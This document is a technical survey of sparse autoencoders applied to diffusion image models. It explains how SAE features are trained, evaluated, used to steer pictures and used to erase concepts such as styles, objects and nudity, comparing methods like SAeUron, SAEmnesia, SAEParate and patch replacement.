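They also measured how much neurons mix concepts in SDXL Turbo, a fast version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL. For each neuron or SAE feature, they sampled ten of the images that activated it most and used CLIP to measure how similar they were. In one encoder block, SAE features scored 0.76 and neurons 0.65, compared with 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images from the same prompt. The first 50 principal components, the kind of direction Haas and colleagues took from the bottleneck of a face model, scored 0.66. In SDXL Turbo's bottleneck, SAE features scored only slightly higher than neurons, 0.70 compared with 0.67.

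### How an SAE takes an activation apart

An SAE has an encoder, which scores every dictionary entry, and a decoder, which adds up the entries with the highest scores. For an activation $h$, the version that most of these studies use is

$$s = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b))\big), \qquad \hat h = b + W_{\text{dec}}\,s = b + \sum_i s_i f_i$$

ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The columns $f_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary vectors, and $b$ is a learned offset. Each SAE feature therefore has a score $s_i$ that can be used to detect a concept and a vector $f_i$ that can be added to an activation to steer the model.

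Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2$$

where $e = h-\hat h$ is the error and $\hat e$ is an attempt to rebuild it from features that have not been active for a long time. Without the second term, many features would stay unused for good. Some SAEs do without TopK and instead add a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores, known as an L1 penalty.

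Suppose an SAE uses the three vectors above as both its dictionary and its encoder, with $b = 0$ and $k = 1$. For the activation (1.2, 1.6), the scores are 1.2 for stripes, 1.6 for fur and $0.6\times1.2+0.8\times1.6 = 2.0$ for glasses. Because $k = 1$, the SAE keeps only glasses, and it reconstructs the activation exactly, since $2.0\times(0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$. Without the glasses vector, it would keep fur and return (0, 1.6), with a squared error of 1.44.

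An SAE can reconstruct an activation exactly and still be wrong about whether the picture contains glasses. Stripes at strength 1.2 and fur at strength 1.6 would give the same activation, and the SAE would still represent it as glasses because that takes one feature instead of two.

Real reconstructions are much less exact. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained SAEs on the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.4. With 20 features per position and prompt conditioning, the SAEs explained 57–63% of the variance. To keep the unexplained part, both teams steer by adding $f_i$ to the original activation instead of replacing it with the reconstruction.

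### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo makes a picture in only one to four steps. The prompt enters its U-Net through 11 transformer blocks. Surkov and colleagues switched off each block in turn, picked the four with the largest effects and trained a separate SAE on each block's updates, meaning what the block adds to its input. They collected these updates at every position of a 16-by-16 grid for 1.5 million prompts. Each SAE's dictionary had 5,120 vectors.

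| Block | Part of the U-Net | Effect of switching it off | What some of its features respond to | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Encoder | Changes the size, orientation and framing of objects | A tuxedo, party lights | Composition |
| mid.0 | Bottleneck | Subtle and hard to describe | The lower right of a face, the left edge of the main object | Unclear |
| up.0.0 | Decoder | Removes local details | Collars, buttons on a suit | Detail |
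| up.0.1 | Decoder | Removes most colours and textures | Shadows, animal hair | Colour, texture and style |

The team tested the features by strengthening or weakening them where they were already active, by painting them onto a chosen area, and by switching on one feature alone with an empty prompt. Weakening a feature in the composition block could remove the people in the background. Features in up.0.1 acted much more locally. When the team weakened them strongly, pixel values changed by 125 on average inside the area where the feature was active and by 27 outside it, compared with 148 and 116 for the composition block. (The caption of their table has inside and outside the other way round, but their text makes the intended order clear.)

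For the composition block, a vision-language model captioned each feature based on the images that activated it. The team then generated new images with an empty prompt and only that feature switched on. These matched the captions almost as well as the original images did, with CLIP scores of 0.19 and 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images. The captioning model had never seen the new images, so this is good evidence that the features cause the content they detect.

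The features were less consistent as detectors. For each feature, the team generated images from the 100 prompts closest to its caption. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with a random baseline of 6%. Poor captions may explain some of the misses.

### Moving features from one picture to another

Surkov and colleagues compared steering with SAE features to two alternatives, transferring neurons and transferring the whole activation. They generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as a cute pig and a cute bunny. For each pair, they outlined the animals and ranked the features by how much more active they were in the pig than in the bunny. They then generated the bunny again while adding the top pig features and subtracting the top bunny features. The test covered nine kinds of edit and 296 hand-checked pairs.

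For the same amount of visible change, SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt in eight of the nine categories. The exception was object deletion, where the object often moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. Transferring the whole activation also worked well, and transferring more SAE features brought the results closer to those of the whole activation. The dictionary's main advantage is that one can choose how much to transfer.

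The highest-ranked features came mostly from up.0.1 for changes of colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for other edits. Few came from the bottleneck, which fits the finding that Stable Diffusion keeps its image quality without its middle stage. Few came from the composition block either, although switching it off rearranges the whole picture. This is probably because the paired pictures share their noise and most of their prompt, so their compositions hardly differ. The ranking detects where two sets of activations differ, but it doesn't show which block produced the edit, because the team transferred features from all four blocks together.

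The dictionaries also worked on models and settings outside their training data. SAEs trained on one-step pictures could steer the four-step version and the original Stable Diffusion XL, which takes 20 or more steps. The original model also uses classifier-free guidance, which combines a run with the prompt and a run without it:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

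If a feature shifts the noise estimate by $\delta$ in both the run with the prompt and the run without it, the output shifts by only $\delta$, because the difference between the runs stays the same. Adding the feature only to the run with the prompt shifts the output by $\omega\delta$. Adding it to that run and subtracting it from the other shifts the output by about $(2\omega-1)\delta$, or $14\delta$ at a typical $\omega$ of 7.5. This explains why a tiger-texture feature had no visible effect when the team added it to both runs, and why adding it to one and subtracting it from the other worked best.

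Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE with 12,288 features and $k = 20$ on layer 18 of FLUX, a diffusion transformer. Adding its features changed pictures in recognisable ways, but the team added each one to the output of layer 18 and every later layer, so the results don't show that an edit at layer 18 alone would be enough.

### When layout and style can be changed

A one-step model can't show how concepts develop during generation, so Tinaz and colleagues used 50 steps. They trained separate SAEs at the start, middle and end of generation, for the bottleneck and for the nearest blocks on either side of it that receive the prompt. To label the features, they ran object detection on 40,000 generated images and gave a feature an object's name if the two covered the same area.

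With these labels, they could predict where each object in the prompt would appear. At the first step, when the predicted picture $P_t$ still showed nothing recognisable, outlines predicted from the bottleneck features overlapped the final object by about 0.26 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of this overlap would happen by chance, since main subjects tend to be near the centre. Accuracy had levelled off by the middle of generation. All three blocks revealed the layout, but the bottleneck was the least accurate because its grid is the coarsest.

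The team then edited the bottleneck in two tests. In the first, they tried to confine an object to a chosen quarter of the picture by adding its features there and subtracting them elsewhere. In the second, they added a feature across the whole picture for a cartoon look, a painting or a beach scene.

| Stage of generation | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edits that succeeded | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Visible change from the style edit (LPIPS) |
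|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Random placement would put the object in the correct quarter 25% of the time. A style edit counted as a success if it increased similarity to the target at all, so the average gain is more informative than the success rate. Early style edits mostly rearranged the scene without applying the style, and late ones changed only minor textures.

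The layout results agree with the probing experiments of Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, in which an object's position could still be read from late activations, but changing them no longer moved the object. The stages are not quite comparable, because the edits used a strength of 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Still, the middle edits already distorted the picture. In one, a teacup in the chosen corner turned into a book while the original book stayed where it was. More strength would therefore probably not have helped.

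Tinaz and colleagues suggest that their early edits had to be so strong because the skip connections and the run without a prompt carry information that bypasses the edit. A vector that large probably pushes the activation out of distribution, as Zeng and colleagues' averages may have done. The 80% is therefore evidence only that one can steer the layout from the bottleneck, and it doesn't contradict the weak effect of Schaerf and colleagues' swaps.

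### Coarse and fine information

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) used SAEs only for detection. They added noise to photographs, ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt and averaged each layer's activations over all positions. They then trained SAEs with $k = 32$ on these averages, and separate small classifiers on the layers' activations.

A classifier identified pet breeds in photographs with 88.6% accuracy using a decoder layer and 70.0% using the bottleneck. Many SAE features from the decoder layer each responded to a single breed, while those from the bottleneck tended to group animals by their position in the picture.

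On Caltech-101, which contains very different objects such as ships and elephants, bottleneck features were the most specific to one class. The team suggests that overall shape is enough to separate these objects, and that the bottleneck represents shape compactly. The decoder layer still gave the best classifier, though by a smaller margin, so a layer can contain more information about a class without having a more specific feature for it.

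The best timestep varied too. Breeds were clearest at timestep 25 of 1,000, where there is little noise, and the Caltech objects at 200.

The SAEs provide weaker evidence than the classifiers. Kim and colleagues scored each feature by the standard deviation of the class labels among its top ten images. This treats the labels as numbers, so the score depends on how the classes are ordered. A feature that responded at random to the 37 breeds would score about 10.7. The decoder layer scored 8.6 and the bottleneck 9.5, so even the better layer's features were only modestly specific to breeds.

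### One concept, several features

The SAE training objective makes it less likely that each concept will have exactly one feature. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes two common problems, using SAEs trained on language models. In feature splitting, separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, for example, replace a general punctuation feature. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but stops responding to cases that a more specialised feature covers.

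A toy model in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) shows why optimizing for sparsity favors splitting features. Suppose pictures contain only stripes, only fur or both, equally often. A dictionary with one feature for stripes and one for fur uses 1.33 features per picture on average. A dictionary with separate features for "only stripes", "only fur" and "both" uses exactly one per picture, so it is sparser, although it represents no new concept.

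Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that, for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty, the best dictionary has no feature that is active only when another one is. Every spaniel is a dog, so the best dictionary can't have one feature for all dogs and another for spaniels. It has to divide dogs into narrower groups or leave the dog feature inactive on spaniels. A missing "dog" feature is therefore poor evidence that the network has no general concept of a dog.

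Something similar seems to happen in diffusion models. Tinaz and colleagues often found several features active on the same bowl of food. At the last timestep, their outline of a church left out its doors and windows. They interpret this as a sign that the model's concepts become more specific as the image forms. Absorption would give the same result, because each timestep has its own SAE, and the late one may have door and window features that activate in place of the church feature.

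### Aligning features with named concepts

*CASL* adds supervision to deal with this problem. It first trains an SAE with an L1 penalty on the bottleneck of models that generate a single kind of subject, such as faces. For each concept, it then learns a linear map from the feature scores to a shift in the bottleneck, using 1,000 photographs and a CLIP loss like the one in Asyrp. It treats the features with the largest weights in this map as the concept's features.

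CASL also measured how widely each concept is spread across features. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that uses only the top few of the 65,536 features. Guessing would give 50%.

| Concept | 1 feature | 4 features | 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67% | 85% | 99% |
| Blond hair | 68% | 84% | 94% |
| Young | 66% | 76% | 86% |
| Big nose | 68% | 74% | 82% |

No single feature detects smiles reliably, but 16 together detect them almost perfectly. Steering, however, was most precise with one feature, and adding more caused more unwanted changes.

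CASL measures precision by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in the others. For smiles, CASL scored 4.5 and Asyrp scored 3.2, but scores varied by more than 2 in either direction and the test used only 32 images per attribute. CASL applied its edit once during generation, while Asyrp made many edits on its usual schedule, which may account for some of Asyrp's side effects.

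It is also unclear how much the dictionary contributes to the edit. With a single feature $i$, the shift at position $p$ is

$$\Delta h(p) = \alpha\, s_i(p)\, w_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $w_i$ comes from the supervised map, not from the SAE's decoder. The SAE determines where the edit applies and how strongly, but CLIP's idea of a smile shapes the vector itself.

### How SAE features differ from h-space directions

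| | Direction in h-space | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| What the vector covers | The whole grid, 32,768 numbers in Haas and colleagues' face model | Usually one position, 1,280 numbers in SDXL Turbo |
| Place in the picture | Fixed | Any position, with its own strength at each |
| Number in use | Usually one for each edited attribute | A few of several thousand at each position |
| How researchers find it | From captions, labelled examples, or the directions that vary or affect the output most | By reconstructing activations, then naming the features |
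| Source | The bottleneck | Any block |

A smile direction in h-space depends on aligned portraits, but an SAE feature isn't tied to a fixed position in the image. This let Surkov and colleagues add tiger texture to a pirate's face. Each feature also comes with a map of where it is active, which a direction alone does not provide. Steering with a feature still means adding a vector, though, and methods that try to erase concepts with SAEs are based on subtracting one.

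Editing with a single SAE feature is not always cleaner than editing with a dense direction. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared single features with the full difference between the activations of a picture and its edited version, applying each only within an outlined object. On SANA-Sprint, a one-step diffusion transformer, single features from the best dictionary achieved 86% of the dense direction's gain in similarity to the requested description, and they changed the area outside the object slightly more (LPIPS of 0.166 against 0.147). These results use the strength that gave the highest gain for each picture, so one fixed strength should give smaller gains.

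Finding the right feature was much of the problem. The team described each feature by the image patches that activate it most and searched these descriptions with text. A search for "red dress" often found features for dresses rather than for red. Subtracting the text vector for "dress" from the query raised the average gain by 40%, but did not consistently prevent changes to the rest of the picture. Xu and colleagues point out that the patches show what activates a feature, while the side effects depend on what its vector adds to the model.

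### What dictionary size and training data decide

A larger dictionary reconstructs activations better, but it also changes which concepts appear to exist. When CASL enlarged its dictionary from 8,192 to 262,144 features, the squared error fell from 0.093 to 0.006. The share of features in regular use fell from 6.3% to 0.39%, but the number in regular use rose from about 520 to about 1,020. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, only about a third of the features in a doubled dictionary are new, and the rest are sparser versions of old ones. Dorrell shows that an ideal dictionary keeps dividing its categories as it grows, until every distinct direction in the data has a feature. A dictionary that is too small merges concepts that tend to occur together, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls hedging.

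Raising $k$ improves the reconstruction, but the SAE must use $k$ features even where the picture has little to describe. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed, and suspect that the SAE uses them to reach the required $k$.

An SAE can also reconstruct activations well while leaving most of its features unused. Among the 150 SAEs that Xu and colleagues trained, one explained 99.97% of the variance with only 1.5% of its features. Subtracting the average activation before training usually increased the number of features used.

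The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend on its training images. With the same diffusion model, *Revelio* found mostly position and pose in the bottleneck when it trained SAEs on pet images, and object classes when it trained them on Caltech-101. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfy the conditions for an ideal dictionary on their training data but increasingly violate them on data that differ from it.

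Researchers training SAEs on diffusion models must also choose how to handle timesteps. Tinaz and colleagues trained a new SAE for each timestep, Surkov and colleagues reused one from a single step, and *TIDE* (2025) gives one SAE the timestep as an input. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) instead trained one SAE on activations from the whole generation process. An ordinary SAE trained this way used much of its capacity on content that carries over from step to step. It explained 58% of the variance in Stable Diffusion 1.5's bottleneck activations, but only 18% of the variance in what each step adds beyond a linear prediction from the previous step. When the team trained the SAE on those additions, it explained 47% and 31% respectively, and more of its features were concentrated at a single step. The errors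 an SAE is trained to reduce therefore partly determine whether a concept seems to appear at one step or build up gradually.

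## Can a concept be erased by changing its sparse autoencoder features?

If an SAE has a feature that responds to horses, turning that feature down wherever it is active might stop the model from drawing horses. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses this idea to erase concepts. It edits activations during generation and leaves the diffusion model's weights unchanged, so the model can draw horses again once the SAE is removed.

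The method also tests whether a concept is localised. If switching off one or two features removes horses and changes nothing else, the model's ability to draw horses depends on a small part of its activations. If the edit has to be much stronger than switching those features off, they may only be good horse detectors.

### How SAeUron removes a concept

To decide where to put the SAE in Stable Diffusion 1.5, Cywiński and Deja switched off each cross-attention block in turn, passing its input straight through, and looked at what the pictures lost. Without the decoder block up.1.2, the pictures lost almost all of their artistic style. Switching off up.1.1 damaged objects the most, but they stayed visible. Cywiński and Deja then trained one SAE for styles on up.1.2 and another for objects on up.1.1, using activations from every timestep. Each SAE has 20,480 features, with about 32 active at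 a time.

The next step is to find the features that belong to the concept. For each feature $i$ at timestep $t$, the method compares pictures that contain the concept with pictures that don't:

$$\text{score}(i,t)=\frac{\mu_i^{\text{with}}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{\text{with}}}-\frac{\mu_i^{\text{without}}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average strength in each group. Suppose a horse feature makes up 3% of all feature activity in pictures of horses and 0.5% in other pictures, so its score is 0.025. A general animal feature that makes up 6% and 5% scores only 0.01, although it is more active than the horse feature in pictures of horses.

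Most features score close to zero. The method discards features that are almost always or almost never active, then keeps those with scores above a very high percentile. For styles, this leaves a single feature at each timestep. For objects, Cywiński and Deja tuned the threshold for each object and kept 1.9 features on average.

During generation, the method checks every position in the image grid at every timestep. If a selected feature's strength $s_i$ is above its usual average, the method replaces it with

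$$s_i'=\gamma_c\,\bar s_i\,s_i$$

where $\bar s_i$ is the feature's average strength in pictures of the concept and $\gamma_c$ is a negative number. The SAE's decoder then turns the edited features back into an activation. For styles, $\gamma_c$ was always −1. For objects it ranged from −1 for waterfalls and jellyfish to −30 for cats, frogs, fish and buildings.

### Why a negative multiplier overshoots

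A feature with vector $f_i$ and strength $s_i$ contributes $s_i f_i$ to the activation, so removing it changes the activation by $-s_i f_i$. Multiplying its strength by $m$ changes the activation by $(m-1)\,s_i f_i$. If $m$ is negative, this change is $1+|m|$ times as large as the change from removing the feature.

If a feature has strength 2, removing it by setting it to 0 moves the activation 2 units along $f_i$, and setting it to −2 moves the activation 4 units. With $\gamma_c=-30$ and an average strength of 0.5, $m$ is −15 and the activation moves 16 times as far as it does when the feature is removed. This distance also grows with $s_i$, so it is largest at the positions where the concept is clearest.

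Negative strengths never occur in normal operation, because ReLU prevents a feature's strength from falling below zero. A strength of 0 means that the SAE detects no horse, but a strength of −2 has no comparable interpretation.

If the selected features were the only source of information later layers used to draw a cat, setting them to zero should be enough to remove it. The edit needs a multiplier of −30, which suggests that other features, or other parts of the network, still carry enough information to draw a cat, and that the edit works by outweighing them. The object SAE also leaves 18% of the activation's variance unexplained, and that part could contribute too.

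### Why styles are easier to erase than objects

Most of these studies measure erasure on UnlearnCanvas, a 2024 benchmark with 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. It includes a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw the objects in those styles, and classifiers that identify both. Every prompt has the form "An image of {object} in {style} style". The benchmark reports three accuracies, shown here for a model with horses erased.

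| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Unlearning accuracy | Images from horse prompts that the classifier does not recognise as horses |
| In-domain retain accuracy | Images of other objects in which it still recognises the object |
| Cross-domain retain accuracy | Images in which it still recognises the style |

Unlearning accuracy can't tell a good picture without a horse from a ruined picture. Both count as successes.

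SAeUron scored 95.8%, 99.1% and 99.4% on the three measures for styles, and 78.8%, 95.5% and 95.6% for objects. SalUn, which retrains selected weights of the diffusion model, did better on objects (86.9%, 96.4% and 99.6%) but worse on styles.

Part of the reason is that an SAE processes one grid position at a time. A style such as a brick pattern appears in nearly every patch of the image, so one feature can cover it. A dog looks different from patch to patch, and the features that SAeUron selects for dogs respond to parts such as ears and paws. Other animals have these parts too, so turning the features down can damage the image of a cat.

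The two blocks also differ in how much the image depends on them. Objects still appeared when up.1.1 was removed, so an edit there has to counteract whatever the other blocks contribute to the object.

The selected features are nevertheless good detectors. Cywiński and Deja trained a simple classifier to name the object using only these features, taken from the run without a prompt so that the text could not reveal the object. It was accurate at most timesteps. But a classifier using the same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than chance. Traces of an object are therefore spread across much of the dictionary, and many of these traces remain after the best detectors are switched off.

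Erasure also depends on the SAE's training data. When trained on only half of the styles, the style SAE reached an unlearning accuracy of 99.8% for those styles and 51% for the others. Recognition of the styles it was meant to keep also fell, from 99% to 67%.

### One feature for each concept

When an SAE splits a concept among several features, it is harder to choose what to suppress. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, tried to prevent this by training the SAE with labels. They started from an ordinary SAE and assigned each of the 70 objects and styles to its highest-scoring feature. They then continued training with an extra loss, which for a picture of a concept $c$ is

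$$-\log\sigma(v_c)$$

where $v_c$ is the assigned feature's value before the SAE selects which features to keep, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the feature responds strongly to its concept. Two more terms discourage object features from rising and falling together with style features, and keep most features inactive.

The training concentrated the concepts in their assigned features. For flowers, the top score rose from 0.017 to 0.040, and a classifier that used only the assigned feature was about as accurate as one that used all the features. As the scores rose, smaller multipliers were enough to erase the concepts, which supports the idea that large multipliers compensate for copies of the concept elsewhere. Because only the multiplier was left to tune, Cassano and colleagues needed 7 trials per object, compared with 210 for a full search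 over multipliers and sets of features.

*SAEmnesia*'s training doesn't change the diffusion model, which represents flowers exactly as it did before. The paper's plain-language summary compares the method to giving every idea "its own labeled drawer" inside the image generator, but the drawers are in the SAE. A single flower feature shows that one can build a good flower detector for this layer, not that the model represents flowers in one place.

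Similar objects still interfered with each other, because nothing in the training separates one object's feature from another's. When the team erased nine objects one after another, unlearning accuracy averaged 92.4%, compared with 64% for SAeUron. But recognition of everything else fell to 60.9%, compared with 48.4% for SAeUron.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, blame this kind of damage on features that several concepts share. Their method, SAEParate, lets each concept use several features but trains the SAE to give different concepts different patterns of activity. For each picture, it averages the feature strengths over all positions, giving more weight to positions that attend to the concept's words in the prompt. Let $u_i$ be the resulting list of strengths, scaled to length 1. For two pictures $i$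 and $j$ of the same concept, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

where $k$ runs over all the other pictures in the batch and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, the two dog pictures have a similarity of 0.9 and the batch also contains a cat whose similarity to the first dog is 0.8. The loss is 0.31. Pushing the cat's similarity down to 0.2 reduces it to 0.001.

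SAEParate also adds a nonlinear layer to the SAE's encoder. On a subset of the benchmark, unlearning accuracy for objects was 58% with an ordinary SAE, 84% with the new loss alone, 48% with the new encoder alone and 96% with both. After training, no two objects shared any of the features selected for erasure.

| Method, erasing objects | Unlearning accuracy | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
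| SAeUron, its authors' figures | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| SAeUron, rerun for the SAEmnesia study | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| SAEParate | 95.2% | 95.9% | 94.3% |

The two rows for SAeUron differ about as much as some of the methods differ from each other. The rerun erased more but also did more damage, as one would expect from a stronger edit, so the size of SAEmnesia's lead depends on which SAeUron row it is compared with.

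A harder test is to erase a combination, such as dogs in a cartoon style, while keeping other cartoons and other dogs. In the table below, style consistency is measured on other pictures in the erased style, and object consistency is measured on other pictures of the erased object.

| Method | Combination erased | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated pictures kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
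| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% | 54.6% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

Kim and colleagues had to adapt SAEmnesia to this task. It uses one feature per object, which is a poor fit here because suppressing a dog feature removes dogs in every style.

SAEParate succeeds here because its training labels define "cartoon dog" as a separate concept from "cartoon flower" and "watercolour dog". It uses feature splitting, with the labels determining where the splits occur. This is useful for erasure but is little evidence that the diffusion model itself represents cartoon dogs, because an encoder with an extra nonlinear layer can detect "cartoon" and "dog" separately and then combine them. The same concern is often raised about overly expressive probes.

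### Training the edit into one block

The methods above have to run an SAE alongside the diffusion model, and anyone with a copy of the model can remove the SAE. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, instead used SAE edits as training data. They took the four SAEs that Surkov and colleagues had trained on SDXL Turbo, scored every feature for the target concept, and picked the block with the top-scoring feature. They kept all features in that block with at least a fifth of the top score, multiplied them by negative factors and decoded the result. They then removed the need for the SAE by fine-tuning the block to produce these edited outputs for prompts that contain the concept and its original outputs for other prompts.

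| Concept | Block | Features | Erased, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | down.2.1 | 2 | 94% |
| Van Gogh's style | up.0.1 | 2 | 96% |
| Church | down.2.1 | 8 | 84% |
| Parachute | down.2.1 | 9 | 46% |

Suppressing one feature removed nudity from an example picture, but suppressing any one of the top five church features did not remove a church. Xiahou and colleagues suggest that objects need more features because they have distinct visible parts, such as a church's spires and walls. The Van Gogh figure overstates the effect of the edit, because the classifier already failed to detect his style in 58% of the original model's one-step pictures. With four steps, the classifier failed to detect the style in 8% of the original pictures and 62% of the edited ones.

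Concept Acupuncturist erased an average of 80% across the four concepts, compared with 44% for SAeUron on the same model. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, both methods erased more than 95% on average, but SAeUron did much more damage to images for prompts without the concept. Their Fréchet Inception Distance from the original model's images was 267 with SAeUron and 82 with Concept Acupuncturist. Xiahou and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and SAeUron's developers, Cywiński and Deja, might have found better settings for it.

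Confining an edit to one block localises it only weakly, because the fine-tuned block holds 13.6% of the U-Net's parameters and three of the four concepts ended up in the same block. Erasing parachutes after churches reduced the success rate for erasing churches from 80% to 64%. Combining the edits for nudity and Van Gogh's style, which are in different blocks, did not lower either success rate, but it changed unrelated pictures more. Erasing nudity also sometimes removed the whole person.

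The fine-tuning targets still come from negative multipliers, between −5 and −9 for the top feature on SDXL Turbo, so the block learns to produce the same overshoot, at least approximately.

### Editing the prompt's features

An SAE can also work on the text encoder, before the prompt reaches the U-Net. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) finds a concept's features in the encoded prompt and steers away from them. Another 2025 method, Interpret then Deactivate, uses such an SAE to check whether a prompt contains the target concept, so that it can leave other prompts unchanged.

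Every cross-attention layer receives the same encoded prompt, so one edit to that encoding affects all of them at every timestep. This avoids having to guess which block to edit.

For the same reason, we can learn little from the edit about where the U-Net represents a horse. The edit stops the text encoder from passing on the request for a horse, but it doesn't change the U-Net's ability to draw one. Cassano and colleagues point out that editing only the text encoder is a weak defence against attacks that exploit the model's deeper representations.

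### When steering ruins the picture

Three members of the SAEmnesia team later studied what these edits do to the activations. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested SAeUron, SAEmnesia and two other SAEs. One was G-SAE, a supervised SAE that Härle and colleagues designed for language models, and the other was the SAE that Surkov and colleagues had trained on block up.0.1 of SDXL Turbo.

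The team recorded activations with and without the edit and checked how many of the edited values fell outside the normal range. With a typical multiplier, 19% did for G-SAE, about 28% for SAeUron and SAEmnesia, and 84% for the SDXL Turbo SAE. The usual length of the activations was about 100, but some edited ones reached 1,000. The lengths fell outside the normal range in 51% of cases for SAeUron and in all cases for the SDXL Turbo SAE. One would expect such out-of-distribution activations from a push many times longer than removal requires.

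The edits often damaged the pictures: a vision-language model detected artefacts in 43% to 61% of them, compared with 2% of pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion model and 1% from SDXL Turbo. The artefacts it checked for were large blobs that didn't match the style, nearly uniform images, and ghostly outlines on flat backgrounds.

Cassano and colleagues then stopped steering with the SAEs and used them only to detect the concept. Their method marks every patch where one of the concept's features is more active than average, along with the patches next to it. It replaces the activation at each marked patch with one from a randomly chosen unmarked patch in the same picture, so there is no multiplier to tune. If a horse stands in a field, activations from the grass and sky replace those of the horse.

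| SAE | Artefacts, steering | Artefacts, replacing patches | Unlearning accuracy, steering | Unlearning accuracy, replacing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| SDXL Turbo | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

For SAeUron and SAEmnesia, replacing patches erased the concept slightly less often but ruined far fewer pictures. Some of the original methods' successes must therefore have been pictures in which the classifier could not recognise anything. Replacing patches also raised recognition of the style from 74% to 87% with SAeUron and from 88% to 98% with SAEmnesia, which makes sense if steering had often replaced the object with a grey blob that had no style.

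The true difference is probably larger than the table shows. Eighteen people judged a sample of 150 pictures and found artefacts in 91% of those edited with SAEmnesia, while the vision-language model detected them in 40%. For patch replacement, the people found artefacts in 10% and the model in 14%. In a separate comparison, people preferred patch replacement in 885 of 927 judgements, excluding 256 ties. In 231 of the ties, they judged both pictures to be bad.

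Counting successful erasures can be misleading, because erasing a concept such as nudity may also damage the picture. In 4,703 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector found 743 exposed body parts. SAEmnesia reduced this to 47 using one feature, but 98% of the edited pictures it produced had artefacts. Replacing patches reduced the count to 27 and the artefact rate to 40%.

Patch replacement doesn't completely solve the problem. With SAeUron, artefacts fell from 98% to 4% for birds but only from 57% to 53% for dogs, and they stayed at 31% for people. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. Another reason may be that a transplanted activation, though ordinary on its own, can be out of place in its new surroundings, like a patch of sky in the middle of a field. Jeong and colleagues found a similar problem when they moved bottleneck activations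 between portraits, because the new activation no longer matched the skip connections.

### The gap between detection and steering

The SAE features worked much better for finding the concept than for removing it. One reason is that steering uses the decoder's vector. Training shapes this vector to help reconstruct activations in which the feature is positive, but does nothing to make the vector's negative represent "no horse".

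SAEs have had similar problems in language models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to detect and steer concepts in text, and SAEs did worse than simple methods at both, although Cassano and colleagues cite it as evidence that SAEs excel at detection. Supervised dictionaries did better at both tasks, as SAEmnesia did in image models. O'Brien and colleagues edited SAE features that control whether a language model refuses a request. This improved safety scores but harmed performance on unrelated tasks, whichever features they changed.

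### What patch replacement implies for localisation

Replacing a patch removes everything the layer contains at that position, including parts of the horse that no selected feature represents. It therefore tests whether the object depends on those positions, not whether it depends on particular features. The size of the replaced area made a large difference for one of the SAEs.

| SAE | Detected patches only | With adjacent patches | With patches up to two away |
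|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 49% | 85% | 89% |
| SAEmnesia | 78% | 91% | 94% |
| G-SAE | 93% | 94% | 92% |

Cassano and colleagues attribute the low figure of 49% to information about an object spreading into neighbouring patches. If so, the activations around a horse contain enough information for later layers to restore the horse about half the time. This explanation also fits their result with SAEmnesia, where filling the marked patches from the nearest unmarked patch erased 60% of objects, while filling them from random places erased 78%.

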